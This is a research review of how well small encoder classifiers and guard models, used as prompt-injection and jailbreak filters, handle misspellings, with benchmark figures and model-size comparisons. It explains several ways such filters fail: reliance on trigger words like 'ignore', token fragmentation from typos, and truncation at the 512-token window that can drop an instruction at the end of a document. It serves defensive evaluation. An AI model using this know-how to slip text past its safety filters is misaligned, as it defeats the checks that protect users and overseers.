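Large generative models can usually rebuild a word from unfamiliar pieces. It is less certain that the small encoders used as filters can do the same, so a filter that recognizes a word in its normal spelling may miss it after a typo. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. A fine-tuned filter bases many of its decisions on a few telling words.
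2. A misspelling replaces the token of such a word with fragments that the network learned from other words.
3. To recover the meaning, the network must rebuild the word from the fragments or infer it from the rest of the sentence.
4. A small classifier fine-tuned on clean text has learned less of both skills than a large language model has.

The evidence for these premises comes from different models and tasks, so it does not test the whole argument on any one filter.

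### Reliance on telling words

The word *ignore* is much more common in prompt injections than in ordinary requests. A filter can therefore reduce its training errors by flagging words like this, without learning to tell an attack from a harmless sentence that contains the same words.

Li and Liu (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this habit, in *InjecGuard*. They compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts using the remaining words. A third of the prompts contain one of these words, a third contain two and a third contain three.

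Every flag on NotInject is a false positive. ProtectAI v2, an open-source filter built on DeBERTa, flagged 43.4% of these prompts but only 13.8% of ordinary harmless ones. It wrongly flagged a question about whether the user can ignore a warning in their code, and its attention weights were extremely high at *ignore*. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of NotInject prompts, but it also flagged 73.2% of ordinary harmless ones, so its result is weaker evidence about particular words.

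Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the role of the words more directly. They took the 113 prompts with three telling words, removed those words and ran the filters again. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with telling words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
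| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words eliminated most of the false alarms from ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2's fell from 13 prompts to 2, and with counts this small the percentages are imprecise. But removing the words eliminated only one of the false alarms from Deepset's filter, so something else about these prompts triggered it.

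The figures for Lakera Guard, a commercial product, also differed between studies. Li and Liu found that it wrongly flagged only 12.4% of the prompts in NotInject. Even if all of those errors were among the 113 hardest prompts, the error rate on them would be 37%, below the 58.5% reported in the other study. The product or its settings had probably changed between the two studies.

Li and Liu also tested their own filter, InjecGuard, for reliance on individual words by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. It labelled some tokens as attacks, although a single token can't be an attack. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and retrained the filter from scratch with these prompts added. Its false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Much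 of the filter's reliance on individual words therefore came from a lack of harmless examples containing those words in the training data.

Results from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) suggest why training produces this behavior. Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa classifier and a much simpler statistical model based on word frequencies. On test prompts similar to the training data, DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 and the simpler model 0.966. Vocabulary alone is almost enough to separate attacks from harmless prompts in such data, so learning anything subtler would barely improve the larger network's score.

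The DeBERTa classifier then blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, which Shire and Kim took from public conversation and instruction data. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. In one training run, 32% of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, and few scored near the middle.

But there may be more than a few telling words. Shire and Kim also tried a fixed list of keywords and patterns, which caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the standard test. The model based on word frequencies must therefore use many more words than a short list contains. Shire and Kim also found that the main cause of false alarms was a structure similar to an injection's. If a filter combines dozens of weak clues with the form of the prompt, one misspelled word should matter less.

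Most of this evidence also concerns false alarms. A word associated with harmful prompts can push a harmless prompt over the threshold, but a harmful prompt without that word may still contain enough other clues to exceed it.

### Fragments learned from other words

A typo in an informative word removes its usual token from the input. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. BERT's tokenizer splits *inspird*, a misspelling of *inspire*, into *ins*, *##pi* and *##rd*.

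Each fragment has its own row in the embedding table, and the values in that row reflect the other words in which the fragment appeared in the network's training data. Fine-tuning does little to correct this, because a training step adjusts a token's row only if the token occurs in the prompts for that step. If the fine-tuning prompts always spell *ignore* correctly, fine-tuning can link its normal token to the label "malicious" but won't do the same for the fragments of a misspelling. Fine-tuning also changes the transformer layers, which all tokens share, so some of what the filter learns about one spelling may carry over to another. How much carries over depends on how similarly the layers already process the two spellings.

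Fragments of a misspelled word are still more useful to BERT than an unknown token. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) replaced BERT's tokenizer with one that split text only at spaces, so every misspelled word became the unknown token, and BERT's accuracy dropped further than it had with fragments. The comparison is somewhat biased against the simpler tokenizer, because it also turned correctly spelled words into unknown tokens if they were missing from BERT's vocabulary.

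### How much encoders recover

The best measurements of recovery in small encoders come from Tao and colleagues, who tested nine embedding models with 23 to 335 million parameters, about the same range as encoder filters. An embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Tao and colleagues scored each model by the rank correlation between people's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences and the similarity of the model's vectors for those pairs.

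The nine models retained 51% to 63% of their clean-text score when 10% of characters were replaced at random, and 87% to 89% when 10% of words were dropped. They were tested on sentence similarity, not filtering, so these figures don't measure how many attacks a filter would miss.

Part of this gap arises because 10% character noise puts an error into about 41% of five-letter words, as calculated earlier. The curves that Tao and colleagues fitted to their results allow a rough correction. For these models, the retained share of the score is approximately

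$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)}\approx e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

where $\rho$ is the score, $\varepsilon$ the noise rate and $k$ the speed of the decline. For word dropout, $k$ is about 1.5 in all nine models. Dropping 41% of words would therefore leave about $e^{-1.5\times0.41}$, or 54%, of the score, which is within the range for character noise. On this estimate, a word with a random wrong character costs an encoder about as much as a missing word.

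That would mean the encoders recover very little from the fragments, but the estimate probably exaggerates the problem. Character noise affects important words more often than random dropout does, because longer words are more likely to contain an error and tend to carry more of a sentence's meaning than words such as *of* and *the*. A random character is also more unusual than most typing errors.

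Earlier work on BERT is consistent with this. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a study in which misspellings harmed BERT-based models significantly more than adding or removing whole words did.

### The comparison with a character-level encoder

If fragmentation causes the loss, an encoder that can't fragment words should lose less. *CANINE* (2021) describes such an encoder, which has no subword vocabulary and processes text as individual characters. It uses hash functions to convert each character's Unicode number into a vector, so it can represent any character, including characters absent from its training data. It then shortens the sequence to save computing time.

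Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three subword encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on the same similarity objective. With 10% character noise, CANINE retained 70% of its clean score, while the subword encoders retained 49% to 55%. With word dropout, all four retained 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character noise.

CANINE lost 30% of its score, while the subword encoders lost 47% on average, so avoiding fragmentation seems to eliminate about a third of the loss. The rest remains even though every unaffected letter keeps its own representation, which is consistent with ByT5's losses on English typos.

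Tao and colleagues regard this as confirmation that fragmentation causes the damage. Testing more than one character-level model would strengthen the case, because CANINE also differs from the other models in architecture and original training, and either difference could contribute to the gap.

The number of changed tokens alone doesn't predict how much a model's score falls. Among the nine embedding models, the one with a SentencePiece vocabulary from T5 had its tokens change the most, but its score declined the slowest. Its decay rate was 5.68, while the others ranged from 6.54 to 8.70. This model may be better at using fragments, or its fragments may preserve more of the word, but one model isn't enough to tell.

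A change in a vector also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. *CharBERT* (2020) measured how far word vectors moved under character noise in three models and compared this with the models' accuracy on noisy text. The most robust model's vectors moved the furthest, by 0.099 on average, while those of ordinary BERT, the least robust, moved by 0.061. A filter can still decide correctly if the vector stays on the correct side of a boundary, whereas sentence similarity depends on the vector's exact position.

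### When the rest of the sentence is enough

The rest of the sentence can make up for a damaged word, but this depends on the task. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a generative model, on clean examples of two classification tasks and then tested it with character noise:

| Characters replaced | News topic | Positive or negative review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 91% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
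| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% |

With a fifth of the characters wrong, the model identified news topics as well as before, but its accuracy on reviews fell by 20 percentage points. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, while a short review may have only one or two that show an opinion. At a noise rate of 30%, accuracy on reviews was barely above the 50% or so expected from guessing.

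Older classifiers that ignore word order also benefit from this redundancy. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a 2007 experiment on two collections of news articles and online discussions, in which errors in up to 40% of the words reduced the classifiers' accuracy less than expected.

Sun and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which a decision depends on one word. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and calculated which words most influenced each decision. BERT classified 92.9% of the clean reviews correctly. One typo in the most influential word lowered this to 69.0%, while one in the least influential word left it at 91.7%. Even ten typos in unimportant words left it at 83.9%.

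These are worst-case figures, because the researchers tried several typos for each word and kept the most harmful. That also explains how ten typos in randomly chosen words could reduce accuracy to 39.3%, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary users' typos aren't selected for harm, so they should reduce accuracy much less. But the experiment shows that a fine-tuned encoder can depend heavily on one word, and that the surrounding text isn't always enough for a correct classification when that word is misspelled.

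Input filtering could resemble either task. A long, explicit harmful request would contain many clues, like a news article, while a short one may differ from a harmless request by a single word, like a short review. Average recall over a mixed test set would hide this difference.

Some misspellings also do little damage because the tokenizer still keeps the stem intact. For example, it splits *robustnesss* into *robust*, *##ness* and *##s*, which include both tokens of the correct spelling. Sun and colleagues found that, of the errors they tried, extra letters did the least harm and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key did the most.

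### Training on clean text

Small classifiers may have learned less about misspellings because of their training data, the size of their networks, or both. The evidence is better for the training data. Encoders see some ordinary typos in their original training text, but fine-tuning on clean prompts does nothing to make a filter use or retain what it learned from them. The fine-tuning set is also small. Before the researchers added the 1,000 harmless prompts, InjecGuard's had about 77,000, too few to cover many misspellings of each telling word.

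Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models of the same size on the same objective, but for one of them they replaced half of the training pairs with clean sentences paired with noisy copies. With 10% character noise, that model retained 59% of its score, compared with 52% for the other. The network could therefore learn to handle misspellings better than it normally does, although most of the loss remained.

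Shire and Kim's training data included attacks with altered characters. Their DeBERTa classifier caught 98.7% of new examples, and even the simple model based on word frequencies caught 96.5%. Small size didn't prevent either from recognizing altered text, but the test used the same types of alteration as the training data, so it doesn't show how they would respond to unfamiliar ones.

None of this separates the effect of size from that of training, which requires a comparison between models of different sizes.

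### Longer sequences and the 512-token window

Fragmentation can also cause a miss without confusing the filter about any word, because the extra tokens take up space. Li and Liu gave InjecGuard the same 512-token limit as Prompt Guard 2. If correctly spelled words take $f$ tokens on average, misspelled words take $g$, and a share $s$ of the words is misspelled, the window holds

$$N=\frac{512}{(1-s)f+sg}$$

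words, ignoring the two markers at the ends. For error-free English, at mBERT's 1.15 tokens per word, this gives the 445 words calculated earlier. If one word in ten is misspelled and each of those takes three tokens, the average rises to 1.335 tokens per word and the window holds only 383 words.

A clean prompt of 400 words would therefore take 460 tokens and fit, but the misspelled version would take 534. If the filter cuts off the excess, it loses the last 22 tokens, or roughly 16 words. It could then miss an instruction at the end of a document even though it would have recognized every word of that instruction.

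Scanning the text in segments avoids this loss but adds chances for a false alarm. A boundary may also separate a request from the context that clarifies it, or split a word between its fragments. In languages with high fertility, text can exceed the window even without any errors. mBERT uses 1.99 tokens per word in Turkish, so the window holds about 257 words. Short chat messages fit in any language, so this problem mainly affects long documents.

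### Text that looks suspicious

A filter might also flag misspelled text because it looks odd. Attack collections contain strange spellings and formats, and a filter may learn to treat them as signs of an attack. Misspellings would then raise both recall and the number of false alarms.

Shire and Kim provide some support for this. They tested four ready-made filters at their default settings and compared the share of ordinary attacks that each caught with the share of attacks containing altered characters:

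| Filter | Ordinary attacks | Attacks with altered characters |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 36.9% | 32.4% |

Three of the four classifiers caught more of the altered attacks than of the unaltered ones. However, the two sets contained different attacks, and the altered ones may have been easier to detect regardless of spelling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spelling.

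Harmless prompts in unusual formats caused many false alarms in the same study. At their default settings, the ready-made filters flagged between 22% and 100% of these prompts. The DeBERTa classifier that Shire and Kim trained flagged 81% of them, compared with 38% of the difficult harmless prompts used to make them. The unusual formatting seems to have roughly doubled the classifier's false alarm rate, though typos may not have the same effect.

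Not all filters react this way. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, reported that altered text can get past some filters while the guarded model still understands it, and that a filter's model family, which determines its tokenizer, predicts whether it is vulnerable. This result concerns one type of alteration, so it does not show that Unigram, or any other tokenization algorithm, is robust in general. TokSuite compared 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers and found no consistent advantage for any algorithm.

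If filters do react to odd-looking text, many of their false positives will come from people who make many typing errors. Many may also come from people who write in languages that the tokenizer splits finely. An operator who sets the threshold on well-edited English won't notice, because the false-positive rate will look acceptable on that text. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested safety filters on Bangla in its native script, in Latin letters and in mixed-language text. Two dedicated guard models blocked up to 63% of offensive prompts that nevertheless deserved an answer. The offensive wording may explain this better than the script or the tokens, so the result is only weak evidence that language plays a part.

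Researchers could help show which effect is stronger by putting an ordinary typo into each telling word in NotInject, whose texts are harmless, and running the filters again. If a filter depends on those words and can't recognize them when they are misspelled, its false alarms should fall, as they did when Li, Yu and colleagues removed the words. If it treats odd spelling as suspicious, its false alarms should stay the same or rise.

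## Whether larger models detect the same prompt more reliably

A larger network might rebuild more misspelled words, but a comparison between a large model and a small one seldom tests this alone. Researchers and developers make comparisons of three sorts:

- They train one design on the same data at several sizes, so that size is the main difference between the models.
- They compare finished models of different sizes, which usually also differ in training data, design and tokenizer.
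- They retrain a model without changing its size, which shows how much can change for other reasons.

Researchers can show that size itself causes an improvement only by training one design at several sizes. Comparing finished models can still help an operator choose a filter. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on unusual segmentations and found wide differences between them, which size can't explain because all three had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

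### What a parameter count includes

The names of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 versions, 86M and 22M, give the number of parameters in the transformer layers only, known as the backbone. The larger version is 3.9 times the size of the smaller one with or without the embedding tables. Including the tables does matter when comparing the larger version with GLiGuard, whose 0.3 billion parameters are roughly three times 86 million but close to the larger version's full total of 276 million.

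Backbone size is probably the better measure of a network's ability to rebuild words. To classify a prompt, the network uses all of its transformer layers but only the embedding table rows for the prompt's tokens. Even a prompt that fills the 512-token window uses at most 512 of the 250,000 rows, or 0.2%. A larger table can still help by keeping more words whole. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 have twelve layers, so the larger one has no extra layers to combine the pieces of a word.

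The two counts can differ greatly in very small models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built classifiers from Pythia, a family of language models whose smallest member has 14 million parameters. They replaced the output table, which a language model needs to predict the next token, with a small classification layer, leaving the smallest model with 7.6 million parameters. If the input table is as large as the output table, only about 1.2 million of these are in the transformer layers.

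### Comparing models prompt by prompt

A higher average doesn't mean that the larger model is better on every prompt. Suppose that two filters read the same 1,000 harmful prompts:

| | Small model catches | Small model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model catches | 820 | 100 | 920 |
| Large model misses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The large model has a recall of 92% and the small one 86%, but the small model catches 40 of the 80 prompts that the large one misses. An operator who replaced the small model with the large one would catch 60 more prompts overall but miss 40 that the small one caught. Blocking a prompt if either model flags it would catch 960 of the 1,000 prompts but cause more false alarms.

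The same two averages, 92% recall for the large model and 86% for the small one, could come from very different tables. If the large model caught everything the small one does, both would catch the same 860 prompts and the large model would catch another 60. At the other extreme, both would catch the same 780 prompts, the large model alone would catch another 140, and the small model alone would catch another 80. An operator therefore can't tell from the averages whether the larger model is a safe replacement.

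The paired counts also help to judge whether a difference is due to chance. McNemar's test, which Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used to compare guard models, considers only the prompts on which two models disagree. If one model alone is right on $b$ prompts and the other alone on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(100-40)^2}{140}\approx 25.7$$

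If the two models were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall is about 3.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

This comparison is informative only if both models have the same false-positive rate. A filter that flagged every prompt would catch all 1,000 and look like the better model in the table.

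### Ordinary spelling mistakes

Several studies have tested models of different sizes on misspelled text, though not on safety filtering. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters long words more often than short ones and leaves numbers unchanged so that a typo can't change the answer to an arithmetic problem. English readers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

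Zhao and colleagues tested three families of instruction-tuned models on language understanding, mathematics and translation in up to 12 languages. The table shows their results with one typo for every ten words. The losses in points are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Relative drop | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% | 2.4, 2.9, 2.3 |
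| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 | 9.5%, 7.9%, 4.3% | 1.7, 2.5, 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 8 | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% | 1.7, 4.0, 2.9 |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, the relative drop shrinks as the models grow. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models have the same relative drop, and the middle one has a larger drop. The number of points lost shows no clear trend with size in any family. The largest Gemma model lost 2.3 points from a score of about 61, while the smallest lost 2.4 from about 24, so the relative drop shrank mainly because the larger model started from a higher score.

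Both measures may understate how much typos hurt small models, because many of the tasks are multiple choice. A weak model gets part of its score on these tasks by guessing, and typos can't lower that part. Still, the larger models in each family clearly scored higher on misspelled text.

The effect of typos also depends on the task. Qwen's average score hardly changed with one typo per ten words when it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but its score on mathematics fell much more. A filter also has only a few labels to choose from, as in the sentence task, so an average that includes mathematics and translation probably exaggerates how much typos affect a filter.

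Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used a method closer to how developers build filters. They fine-tuned nine models on clean text, then tested them on both clean and misspelled text in six languages. They took most of the misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history by looking for words that an editor had changed by one letter. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding names in a text, and working out from a short request what the user wants.

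Five of the nine models belong to Google's mT5 family and differ mainly in size. The table gives their average loss over all three tasks and their accuracy on inference. Inference has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. The last column is a calculation of how much of each model's lead over guessing disappeared.

| mT5 model | Points lost, all tasks | Inference, clean | Inference, misspelled | Lead over guessing lost |
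|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 2.47 | 69.1% | 64.6% | 12.5% |
| 580 million | 2.95 | 79.5% | 73.6% | 12.7% |
| 1 billion | 2.76 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 billion | 2.64 | 86.0% | 80.9% | 9.8% |
| 13 billion | 2.27 | 87.3% | 82.9% | 8.1% |

The paper's text calls the smallest mT5 model the most vulnerable, but that model's average loss is the second lowest of the five. This is at least partly because its accuracy on clean text was low, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. When corrected for guessing, the loss on the inference task falls fairly steadily as models get larger. But the improvement is modest. The largest model has over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the share of its lead over guessing that it lost was still about two thirds as large.

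Across model families, however, choosing the model with more parameters would not have given the operator more robustness. BLOOM and Falcon, with 7 billion parameters each, lost an average of 4.27 and 3.67 points, while XLM-R, an encoder with 279 million, lost 3.29. These averages don't cover exactly the same languages, because BLOOM and Falcon each lack support for two of the six. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text matters, and that generative models may be at a disadvantage in finding names.

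All nine models lost less than one point on the short user requests. These texts contained only about a third as many misspellings as the inference examples, and a request to play an album probably has several words that reveal its purpose. A task this easy leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

### The same tokenizer at three sizes

Altıntaş and colleagues controlled more of the other differences. They trained the version of their model that uses the Llama-3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Its average relative drop on altered questions was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, respectively. They concluded that model size has little effect on robustness and that the choice of tokenizer matters more.

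That average covers many kinds of alteration, and size helped with only some of them:

| Alteration | 300 million | 1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, scanning errors and other noise, English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same kinds of noise, other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Decorative Unicode characters | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
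| Average over all categories | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The largest model's drop on English noise was less than half the smallest model's, but decorative characters were equally difficult for both. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how model size affects the handling of ordinary misspellings.

Some of the improvement could still be chance. Three 1-billion models trained from different starting values had drops of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14 on English noise, and two of these match the 7-billion model's result. One of those two is the original 1-billion model, but the size comparison lists its drop as 0.15, so the published figures for this category are inconsistent. The evidence for an improvement is stronger in the other languages, where the three 1-billion models had drops of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the 7-billion model.

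Accuracy on clean questions also rose with size, from 78% to 87% to 93%. Applying the average drops to these figures suggests that the models answered roughly 58%, 64% and 73% of the altered questions correctly. Much of the larger models' advantage on altered text therefore comes from answering questions better in general.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested other developers' models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the drop on English noise was 0.12 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.06 at 1.7 billion and 0.01 at 4 billion. From 4 billion to 30 billion, it stayed between −0.03 and 0.04 (a negative drop means that the model did better on the altered questions). Greater size seems to have helped only up to about 4 billion parameters, perhaps because these easy questions left little room for improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Alibaba used larger models to help train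 the smaller ones.

Most input filters are smaller than any model in the Qwen3 comparison. If the pattern in that comparison held for filters, doubling the size of a filter could help more than doubling the size of a guard model. It may not hold, because the Qwen3 models are generative and were answering general knowledge questions, and the studies of classifiers show a less regular pattern.

### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

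Howe and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. They used ten Pythia models, which share the same training text, and versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on 20,000 examples of each task. Two tasks are everyday classification problems, spam and film reviews. Two more, called Helpful and Harmless, use people's preferences between chatbot answers. The last two are artificial: in one the model judges whether two passwords match, and in the other it judges which of two words is longer.

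The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest models on unaltered text, using the lowest result among the training runs:

| Task | Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
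| Matching passwords | 99.5% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Word length | 87.6% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its accuracy on spam is only one percentage point higher, though that halves the number of errors. On film reviews and the Harmless task, its accuracy is over nine points higher.

Howe and colleagues then ran automated searches for altered inputs that would change a classifier's decision. They counted only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly before the alteration, so that its existing mistakes would not be counted as a lack of robustness.

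The largest Pythia model was much harder to mislead on film reviews than the smallest. One search misled the smallest model in almost 100% of cases and the largest in less than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million, and size made no visible difference on word length. For the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews and the Harmless task, didn't help on spam, and had no clear benefit on the Helpful task.

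These results show that a larger classifier is not always more robust. They also show that accuracy on clean text is a poor substitute for a robustness test, since the spam classifiers were all accurate but differed in how easily an automated search could mislead them. The results don't show how often typing errors would mislead the same classifiers, because typos, unlike the search, aren't aimed at a model's weak points.

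Results were more regular on the study's one generative task, where Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to refuse harmful requests became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues think the safety training explains this, because in their own training experiments larger models learned more from each example.

### What larger models gain from altered examples

Those experiments used adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples that previously misled it. Howe and colleagues started from the fine-tuned classifiers and repeated three steps:

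1. Run the automated search against the current model, and add 200 altered examples to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from the clean data.
3. Train the model on them, then return to step 1.

After five rounds, the success rate of the search had fallen from over 90% to below 20% on several tasks. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

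Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, so they learned more from each altered example. But each round took more computing power, and they used more in total than the small models. For instance, if a model ten times as large needed half as many rounds, and each round took ten times as much computing power, it would use five times as much in total. A developer with few altered examples would have reason to prefer the larger model, while one who can easily generate more could make up the difference by training a small model for longer.

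Large models that were more robust at the start kept their advantage through this training but didn't increase it, because the small models improved in proportion.

Model size mattered more when the test alterations differed from those in training. Large models kept most of their gains when the alterations changed form slightly, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the form changed a lot, no model kept its gains reliably. This matters for misspellings because no training set can include every way of misspelling every word. A larger filter might need fewer examples to recognize an unfamiliar error, but Howe and colleagues didn't test natural typos.

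At any given model size, an attacker could also offset a doubling of the computing power the defender used for further training with less than a doubling of their own. The defender's disadvantage shrank in larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continued, but none of the models they tested had reached that point.

### Two sizes and two versions of Prompt Guard

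For actual input filters, Meta's results are a useful example because they include both a change of size and a change of training. The first Prompt Guard and the larger Prompt Guard 2 have the same 86-million-parameter backbone. Meta tested them and the 22-million version on a private collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts:

| Filter | Backbone | English recall at 1% false positives | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual |
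|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86 million | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 86 million | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 22 million | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 has 8.8 percentage points higher recall than the 22M version. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the 86M version would miss 25 and the 22M version 113. But the retrained 86M filter's recall was 76 points higher than that of its predecessor of the same size. Even the new 22M filter caught over four times as many harmful prompts as that predecessor, so in this case the changes between versions mattered far more than size.

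The first version had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. This is possible because AUC reflects the whole range of scores, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. If a small share of harmless prompts score close to 1, the threshold must be even higher, and most harmful prompts then fall below it.

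Meta attributes the rise in recall to a new loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors during training. The new function adds a penalty when the network produces overly extreme values for harmless prompts. However, Meta also expanded the training data, changed the tokenizer and replaced the old labels with just "benign" and "malicious". Without separate tests of each change, outsiders can't tell how much the loss function contributed or whether the tokenizer made any difference.

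The comparison between the two sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the two versions start from different encoders with different vocabularies, and only the 86M version's encoder had multilingual training. Meta attributes the smaller version's weaker results in languages other than English to this difference in training. That version's multilingual AUC is lower than even the first Prompt Guard's. For English prompts, the difference in the encoders' original training may add to the effect of size or hide part of it.

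The gap between model sizes also depends on the test. Meta ran the filters on AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on software agents, and set each filter's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. The 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks, the 22M version 78.4%, and the first Prompt Guard 67.6%. On both tests, retraining at the same size had a larger effect than quadrupling the backbone's size.

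The high recall on Meta's private test also doesn't hold for every collection of attacks. Shire and Kim found that Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 36.9% of their ordinary attacks at its default threshold. Their attacks and threshold differed from Meta's, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the gap between the larger and smaller models could depend just as much on the choice of test. Meta's published results include no comparison of correctly spelled and misspelled versions of the same prompts.

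### When the smaller guard model scores higher

Some evaluations of guard models have even found an advantage for the smaller model. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful, and found this in two families:

| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 4.1% |
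| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

Young suggests that smaller models may be less prone to overfitting, or learning details of the training data that don't apply elsewhere. For Llama Guard, a simpler explanation is that the 1B model flags far more prompts of every kind, which raises its accuracy because almost two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. If only half had been harmful, the two models would have scored 60.9% and 59.6%.

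A rough correction suggests that most of the 1B model's lead comes from its higher false-positive rate. If an operator used the 8B model and also flagged a random 34% of the prompts it passed, the false-positive rate would rise to 35.9%, the same as the 1B model's, and the share of harmful prompts caught would rise to about 48.5%. The 1B model's lead would then fall from 36 points to 9. Lowering the 8B model's threshold should work better than random flagging, so the true difference is probably smaller still, and the 8B model might even be ahead.

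ShieldGemma's two sizes have similar error rates on harmless prompts, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But when Young gave the 2B model its instructions in seven formats, accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. That 20.7-point range is almost three times the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes. Young didn't run the same test on the 9B model, so the ranking could change with the format of the instructions.

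In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude, from a much larger test, that a larger guard model isn't necessarily better. They collected over 150 safety policies in fields such as finance, law and education, and used language models to write matching pairs of harmful and harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485 at 1 billion parameters and 0.423 at 8 billion. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 0.774 at 3 billion parameters and 0.749 at 5 billion.

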